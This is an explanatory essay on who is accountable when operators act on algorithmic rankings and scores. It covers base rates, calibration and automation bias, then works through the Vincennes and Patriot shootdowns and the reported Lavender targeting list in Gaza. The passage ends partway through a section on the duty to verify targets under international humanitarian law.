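# Accountability when people act on AI rankings and scores they cannot question

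## What operators see, what they cannot ask, and what accountability means

Many institutions now use artificial intelligence to sort patients, posts, faces or places before a person decides what to do about them. A hospital system marks patients who may be developing sepsis, a police search returns the faces most like the one on a camera, and a military system lists possible targets. In each setting a person, the operator, takes or approves the final action. The operator may be a nurse, a content moderator, a detective or a targeting officer, and works from a display, meaning the screen, list, alert or queue that shows the output. When the output is wrong and someone is harmed, lawyers and philosophers disagree over whether the operator, the organisation, the developer or no one should answer for it.

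Legislators often require a person to take part in algorithmic decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and note that more than forty American government policies require human involvement or oversight. They also argue that regulators often add this person carelessly, in ways that set up both the person and the larger system to fail. How far this applies to a given job depends on what the operator can see and find out.

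### From data to action

What an operator sees on the screen depends on choices people make at several steps. An organisation gathers data at a particular time and for a particular purpose. Developers fit a model to past examples, and the model gives each new item a score, which rises with the estimated chance that the item is what the organisation is looking for. Someone picks a threshold, and items that score above it are flagged. Software sorts the flagged items by score. A designer decides how many rows fit on the screen, which of them appear in red, and whether to show the score at all. The operator then opens an item and accepts it, dismisses it or passes it on. If an early step introduces an error, such as an out-of-date record, the result looks the same on the screen as a sound one.

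The order, emphasis and stated confidence of the displayed results then influence the operator's decision. For order, the clearest evidence comes from fingerprint work. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues rearranged the results of database searches and gave the lists to 23 examiners as part of their normal casework. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Some wrongly identified a print at the top of the list when the correct one was further down.

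Marking some areas for attention, such as with a box on an X-ray, also affects how people treat the unmarked areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the system had failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the system's prompts. The study was small and its organisers deliberately included many errors in the test set, so the size of the drop can't be generalised to clinics.

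Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment tested the effect of stated confidence. They asked 149 people, recruited online, to compare a surveillance image with three candidate faces carrying randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the 98 as more similar to the culprit, giving it an average of 4.21 out of 7, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores made no difference to which face they picked, and each face drew about a third of the choices. All three candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants picked one of them. For these untrained participants, being given a list of suspects seems to have done more harm than the scores.

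### Base rates, queues and calibration

Take 10,000 items, of which 1%, or 100, are truly harmful. The system detects 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. That gives 90 true flags and 495 false ones, 585 in all, so a flag is right about 15% of the time. A vendor could still truthfully call the system 95% accurate, because 9,495 of the 10,000 items end up on the correct side of the line. (A program that flagged nothing at all would be 99% accurate.)

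The figure is low because the base rate, the share of items that are harmful to begin with, is low. If one item in ten were harmful, the same system would produce 900 true flags and 450 false ones, so two in three flags would be right. Sánchez cites a real example of this effect, a sepsis model deployed in hundreds of American hospitals. When researchers checked its alerts, 12% were right.

Test conditions can make an AI's marks look more reliable than they would be in practice. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass. They set the highlighting boxes to 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so the boxes marked 80% of the diseased images and left 80% of the healthy ones clear. About 96 boxes would be right and 12 wrong, so a box would be right 89% of the time. Where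 only 1% of X-rays show a nodule or mass, a box with the same settings would be right about 4% of the time. Someone who learned to trust the boxes on the study's X-rays would trust them too much there.

Now suppose that staff can review only 200 of the 585 flags. A perfect ranking would put all 90 harmful items among those 200. A random shuffle would put about 31 there. Say that the ranking manages 60:

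| | Flagged and reviewed | Flagged, never reviewed | Never flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 140 | 355 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 385 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

No human sees 9,800 of the items, including 40 of the harmful ones. The threshold kept 10 of those 40 from review and the ranking kept out the other 30, before anyone opened the queue. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes the same arrangement in content moderation, where software determines which posts look suspect, and which of those go to a person instead of straight to removal, before any moderator is involved.

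The reviewers cannot discover these losses from their own work, however careful they are, so someone has to sample the items they never see. A random 200 of the 385 unreviewed flags would include about 16 harmful items, enough to reveal the problem. But a random 200 of the 9,415 unflagged items would include none about four times in five, so an organisation that wants to know what its system misses needs a much larger sample of those.

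A confidence score is a number that the system attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be right. Scores are well calibrated when they match the share of outputs that prove correct. In the same example, 90 of the 585 flagged items are harmful. If the display printed "90%" beside every flag, about 527 would have to be harmful for the scores to be calibrated. Printing "15%" beside every flag would be well calibrated but wouldn't help the operator choose what to open first. Printing "30%" on the first 200 and "8%" on the rest would be both calibrated and useful. A system can also rank items perfectly while overstating its confidence in every one, so a good ranking is not evidence of good calibration.

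Calibration also often fails to carry over to new settings. A score that developers tuned where one item in ten is harmful will overstate the risk where only one in a hundred is. Some scores are not probabilities at all. A 96 in a face search, for example, may measure only how closely two images resemble each other on the vendor's own scale. Operators are badly placed to notice these problems. As Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a population.

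### Why the operator cannot ask

An operator who doubts an output may be unable to question it because the model is too complex. Large models consist of millions or billions of adjusted numbers, none of which can be read as a reason for the output. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a hospital tool that finds tumours from faint correlations between pixels. If the hospital bought the tool because it detects what human vision cannot, a doctor asked to verify its findings by eye will be unable to do so.

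Secrecy is a separate obstacle to questioning a score. A vendor may protect the model as a trade secret, or security classification rules may bar the operator from knowing which sources fed it. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, distinguishes three causes of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, which training might reduce, and the nature and scale of the algorithms.

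Clyde describes moderators who follow strict instructions, tick boxes that correspond to removal policies, and face pressure to work faster. Even a fully transparent model would be little use to someone with ten seconds per item and nobody to consult.

Who can remove an obstacle depends on which one it is. A court or a purchasing contract can lift secrecy. A manager can hire staff or set up a way to contact the analysts. Complexity is the hardest to remove, though an organisation can count how often an opaque system errs without understanding why.

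### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong guidance, as when a reviewer accepts some of the 495 false flags. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert appeared. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, means rejecting automated advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

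*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) measured both forms. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. Incorrect support, meaning false or missing alerts, raised errors by 86.6%, and participants overlooked 28.7% more errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software. Sánchez reports a starker result for errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. However, the experimenters had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, and the answers had no consequences.

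Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends heavily on who is working and under what conditions. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did something close to their real job. Kahn and colleagues found that 236 cadets at the West Point military academy were less prone to the bias than comparable members of the public. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes conflicting findings on time pressure and suggests that its influence may vary with the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

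Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An organisation that installs a reliable system should therefore expect its staff to check it less, and can plan for that. This weakens the excuse that an operator simply failed to pay attention.

The excuse is still common, and it makes the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. The term comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019; first posted April 2016). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

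One of her main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

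Elish does not argue that operators in this position are blameless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, as Htin recounts, was streaming a television show. But Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while that software was in control. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

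Elish's counter-example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish observes that the technicians could not have known of the malfunction unless patients reported pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault. Operators may be best protected when investigators find the evidence before an accident becomes public.

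### Forms of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, court, auditor or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because no one in particular has to question it.

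The mildest form of accountability is having to explain a decision, and even this fails when the operator can only say that the item was first on the list. In discipline, an employer or a professional body judges the operator against the standards of the job, and the result can be retraining, dismissal or the loss of a licence.

Civil liability makes someone pay the injured party, usually after proof of negligence. Htin uses the Learned Hand test, which American courts often apply: a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the gravity of the loss. In the example of 10,000 items, reviewing the 385 leftover flags would expose 30 harmful items, or about one for every 13 reviews. If a missed harmful item does more than 13 times as much damage as a review costs, skipping the reviews is negligent under this formula. The organisation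 is the party that could have paid for the reviews, so a negligence claim over those items belongs with it rather than with a reviewer who never saw them.

Criminal liability carries punishment and generally requires intent, recklessness or serious carelessness. It tends to fall on individuals, particularly in government. When Bovens wrote, most European countries exempted public bodies from prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government.

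An organisation has a duty to repair harm even if no individual is found to be at fault. This duty covers compensating the person harmed, correcting the record and fixing the system. Bovens notes that ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, can still be very effective in securing redress. Accountability through repair suits what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Its weakness is that an organisation can pay compensation without changing its practices.

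### Four kinds of information and two conditions

Each of these forms of accountability depends on someone having the relevant information. It is useful to ask of a case what information would have changed the outcome, who needed it, and when. There are four main candidates.

A model explanation, such as a highlighted region of an image or a written rationale, is an account of why the model gave a particular output. People who ask for transparency usually mean explanations of this kind. Sánchez warns that explanations computed after the fact are approximations, and that a persuasive one may raise trust without helping anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers have tested this concern in experiments.

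Provenance is where the data behind an output came from, how old they are and who last checked them. An operator can use it without understanding the model. For example, an old date beside a record is enough to prompt a phone call to check it.

The measured error rate is how often the system has been found wrong in the setting where people use it. In the worked example, 85 of every 100 flags are false. The operator needs that figure, and the manager who sets the threshold and the staffing probably needs it more.

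A decision record logs what the display showed the operator, for how long, and what the operator did with it. It usually comes too late to prevent the first error, but it gives a forum evidence to examine, which can count for or against the operator. It may show that the operator dismissed a warning in two seconds, or that no warning ever appeared. An explanation right is a legal entitlement to any of the four, whether the operator, the affected person or a court holds it.

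None of this helps unless the operator has time to use it and authority to stop the action. One reviewer on an eight-hour shift has two minutes and 24 seconds for each of 200 flags, or 49 seconds each if a manager asks for all 585. Authority means that the operator can halt or delay the action without first proving that the system is wrong. Elish writes that the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was malfunctioning but had too little information or authority to correct it. Htin uses "warm body" for a role in which the operator has no influence. Someone in that role can know that a flag has a 15% chance of being right but be unable to hold it back.

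## Air defence crews: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Air defence crews generally have the authority to hold fire, but they may have only a minute or two to use it. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American missile batteries shot down two friendly jets. The software in both cases followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. But official inquiries examined both cases in detail, and had to decide how to judge crews who had acted on a wrong identification.

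### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The main account of what followed is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), from an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

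The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and sent electronic queries, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but a Mode II reply suggests a military aircraft. The Airbus answered only in Mode III, with the code 6760. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, on a separate indicator. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters.

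Fogarty's team found that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the code, with that day's atmospheric conditions carrying the signal unusually far. The supervisor had selected the Airbus as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the Airbus, but he had to move the indicator's listening area by hand, and it stayed over Bandar Abbas. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the Airbus on the large screens.

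Few people challenged the label. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor had also looked for the flight in the airline timetable and found nothing. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's delay.

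At 06:51 Greenwich time the crew told the regional task force commander that they would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. Rogers held off when the aircraft reached 20 miles. The altitude reports reaching him were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, one of the console operators, began calling out a falling altitude. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile hit the Airbus 38 seconds later.

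The ship's data tapes contradicted much of what the crew had reported or later remembered:

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout; about 12,400 feet at 06:54 | Descending; 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Position | Inside the airway, about three miles from its centreline | Off its route and moving to attack |

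The inquiry traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading taken about 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the Airbus was falling into the sea. The ship's radio operators had also said the correct altitudes aloud in their warnings, reading out 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet over about three minutes.

### How the displays handled altitude and track numbers

Rogers and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens, which showed each aircraft as a symbol with its position, course and speed. The screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a figure on a small read-out at each console once the operator had selected an aircraft. To know whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the figure, wait, and read it again.

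Rogers was following the gunboats on his large screen and did not normally use his own read-out. He relied on his senior air-warfare officer, who relied on the coordinator's increasingly agitated reports. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the inquiry and wrote that the air-warfare officer could have seen the altitude increasing with a quick look at the console directly in front of him.

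The aircraft's track number, the shared label ships use for a contact, also changed. The Vincennes first reported the Airbus to other ships as track 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. Software on the Vincennes matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later a British ship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would get the strike aircraft's data instead of the Airbus's.

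One operator on the Vincennes did select track number 4474, for five seconds, while the aircraft carrying it was flying at 448 knots. The crew reported 445 knots for the Airbus, though the similarity could be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out a track mix-up because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, but that doesn't rule out someone using the old number, 4474. The coordinator who called out the falling altitude remembered the change to 4131, though, so he at least seems to have known which number was current.

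### What the Vincennes inquiry blamed

The Pentagon's first public account repeated the errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been outside its normal air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

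Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised him said the coordinator had become convinced that he was watching an F-14 and fitted later evidence to that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator might simply have confused the altitude with the range, which was falling, or that he might have called out only the range and others might have taken it for the altitude.

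The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that no one in the Navy had been negligent or culpable. It held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle, and Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility. He thought Rogers had acted reasonably, given that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings, and that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

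The reviewers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Crowe considered both the F-14 label and the altitude reports less important. He argued that without the label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have treated it the same way.

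Crowe's argument defends the crew but moves the question of responsibility up the chain of command. The task force's standing guidance labelled every track originating in Iran, including airliners, "unknown assumed enemy". If that label was enough to bring the ship to the point of firing, whoever wrote the guidance had a large part in the outcome. Crist ordered the guidance corrected.

No one on the ship received a lasting official punishment from the inquiry. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that officials had faulted a commander for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crist had issued one officer an administrative censure, but a memorandum in the US Department of Defense file instructed him to withdraw it.

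### The Tornado and the one-minute decision

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. Its main purpose during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a Royal Air Force Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down as it returned to base, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

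The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered a transponder query. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types in use around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

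The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried the object and got no response. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

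Several independent checks were missing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying without a working transponder. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but no one had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler system that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

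The battery also had little outside information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Planners had also routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

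All the contributory factors the board listed concern equipment, rules, training or planning. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, similarly told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its rules of engagement, and that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The recommendations included checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and making the cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure.

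### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how their precaution failed. He writes that batteries left the system in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so the computer could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

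In April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare to fire. But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, died (The Register, 2004).

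The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that no one had been determined enough to fix it. It also found that Patriot batteries could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, because air defence systems did not reliably share or match their tracks. Finally, it criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq.

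Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two friendly aircraft were lost, or one per 20,500 sorties. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. The second figure is closer to what a crew needed to know when deciding whether to fire, although the first sounds excellent. The 18% also leaves out any false classifications on which crews did not act.

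The panel recommended repairing the transponder system, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and improving the links between air defence systems. It also recommended redesigning Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control, but these changes would not be enough unless operators also had more time and practice. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

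### Which information would have helped

The Vincennes crew misread correct sensor data, whereas the Patriot crew believed the computer's wrong classification of the Tornado. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made things worse aboard the Vincennes, where the recorded data were more accurate than the coordinator's reports.

Provenance would have been the most useful of the four kinds of information on the Vincennes. If the indicator had shown that its Mode II reply came from the area around Bandar Abbas, the identification supervisor could have discounted it several minutes before the launch. Fogarty recommended making the listening area follow the selected aircraft automatically. Rogers also needed to see the word "climbing" or "descending" on the large screen, and Crowe asked the Navy to look into this.

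A model explanation would have added little, because Aegis did not identify aircraft types. An error rate, such as how often airliners failed to answer warnings, might have helped more. Rogers gave weight to the aircraft's failure to answer, but the Airbus pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf region each week. Commanders who knew how often airliners failed to answer could have told their captains that silence was weak evidence of a threat.

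In the Tornado case, an explanation might have helped a little. A list of the criteria the object had met would have shown the crew that a descending jet with a dead transponder could meet them too. But a minute is not long to work that out, particularly for people trained to fire early. The list, together with records of transponder failures in past exercises, would have been more useful to the officers who approved the criteria before the war. A working link to headquarters would probably have helped the crew more than any explanation of the computer's reasoning.

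Before giving his order, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case needed to know that the batteries were in automatic mode, so an order to make them ready would cause them to fire. None of the four kinds of information covers this, because they concern whether the system's last output was right, and he needed to know what it would do next.

The decision record had its greatest effect after the deaths, in the Vincennes inquiry. Engineers received the tapes three days after the shootdown and could reconstruct which buttons console operators had pressed. But the system did not preserve the console actions of the people with the most authority: Rogers, his air-warfare officer and the tactical action officer.

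### Who answered above the crews

Fogarty formally named the task force commander as a party to the inquiry, along with Rogers and two of his officers, so one person above the ship had to explain his actions. The commander had approved the engagement by radio without a usable live data link, so he could not check the reports from the Vincennes. The inquiry found his decision correct. Fogarty worked for Crist, whose command included the task force, so the organisation that had issued the guidance also conducted the review.

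In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In a 1992 paper, he had warned against relying on automatic mode, but he had made no headway with the officials who developed the system and its training. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own warning, but the Defense Science Board's criticism of the training and automation supports him.

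The Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, and the Army changed its training to teach crews that the system could be wrong. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests. In their published recommendations, the British board and the Defense Science Board called for repairs and reforms, but not for any official or contractor to answer for the original choices.

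These outcomes only partly fit the idea of the moral crumple zone. The proposed reprimand fits well, but the American authorities defended the Vincennes crew and put most of the blame on Iran. Protecting the operators did not lead anyone to look harder at the people who had specified their equipment.

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that procurement officials and contractors set up the crews to fail in both cases. Contractors often develop military software with little input from the people who will use it, and hear from them only in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding accepts that human error also played a part. His clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, when a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about it and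 had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

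## The Lavender list of suspected fighters in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers reportedly chose whom to attack in Gaza from a list produced by Lavender, a system that learned from examples, whereas the Aegis and Patriot crews were reacting to something on a radar screen. Abraham (2024) described the system in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published on 3 April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. His sources were six intelligence officers who had used AI targeting in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. All six spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

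### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and someone had to gather evidence about each one. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for bombing at home, whatever their rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so the army used Lavender to find them.

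According to an archived copy of the investigation, the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Almost everyone received a rating from 1 to 100, and anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists frequent changes of phone or address among the things that might raise a rating in such a system.

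About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. One senior officer, B., said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women.

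Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man came home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night and with his family inside. Two officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

Some of these figures are better supported than others. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the 20-second figure came from B. alone and applied only to suspected junior members. The officers also disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior members stopped after a week or two, to save bombs. The army reportedly approved the list at about that time. Another officer said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software a few weeks later. Nobody outside the military knows how many people died because Lavender had listed them.

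### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it weighs the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. It denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

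IDF (2024), a longer statement that the military updated in October 2026, describes three human decisions. An analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The military says Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying anyone. It argues that such tools make mistakes less likely because they give analysts more of the relevant information.

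The reply mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so the two accounts could both be true on that point. But they contradict each other about what the software does. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that rated people by how similar they were to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not name Lavender, but a system like the one he described does predict whether someone is a militant.

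The military could do a lot to settle the argument over checking by publishing how long analysts typically spent on a name from Lavender and what share of the names they rejected, figures that neither statement gives.

### How many names were wrong

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The 10% comes from a sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower. If the staff had checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people.

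A bigger problem is how the staff defined a mistake. They reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. Police officers and civil defence workers have ties to that government but are generally civilians under the law of war. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to flag similar people. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked such people as correctly identified.

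Because few of Gaza's residents were fighters, a list with 3,700 wrong names would include only about one in 600 of the residents who were not.

Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these errors. B. said most of the mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the check. Even if half of the people wrongly listed were women, 1,850 men would remain on the list.

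### Moving the threshold

B. also said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The real thresholds are secret, but invented numbers can show the effect:

| Threshold | People listed | Fighters | Not fighters | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 28,000 | 9,000 | 24% |

Suppose the army checked its sample with the threshold at 80 and found that 10% of the names were wrong. Someone then lowers the threshold to 70. This adds 17,000 people to the list without an officer making a decision about any of them, and 7,000 of them are not fighters. The error rate among the new names is 41%, but officers who remember the check still think it is 10%. The estimate of 3,700 wrong names therefore holds only if the army drew its sample at the threshold that produced the list of 37,000.

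A higher threshold has a military disadvantage because it also excludes fighters. Raising it from 80 to 90 in the table removes 1,500 people who are not fighters, but also 8,500 who are. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, describes the same trade-off in face recognition and argues that armies should accept fewer false matches than police do, because the consequences can be worse.

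The scores may not be probabilities either. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. This method starts with a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. To turn that resemblance into a probability, the developers would also need to estimate how many militants are in the population. An article from West Point's Lieber Institute instead describes ordinary supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. That method can also produce scores that don't match the true probabilities.

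### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers precautions in attack. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) explains that people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, including in their choice of weapons, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but these duties are widely accepted as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots notes that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status.

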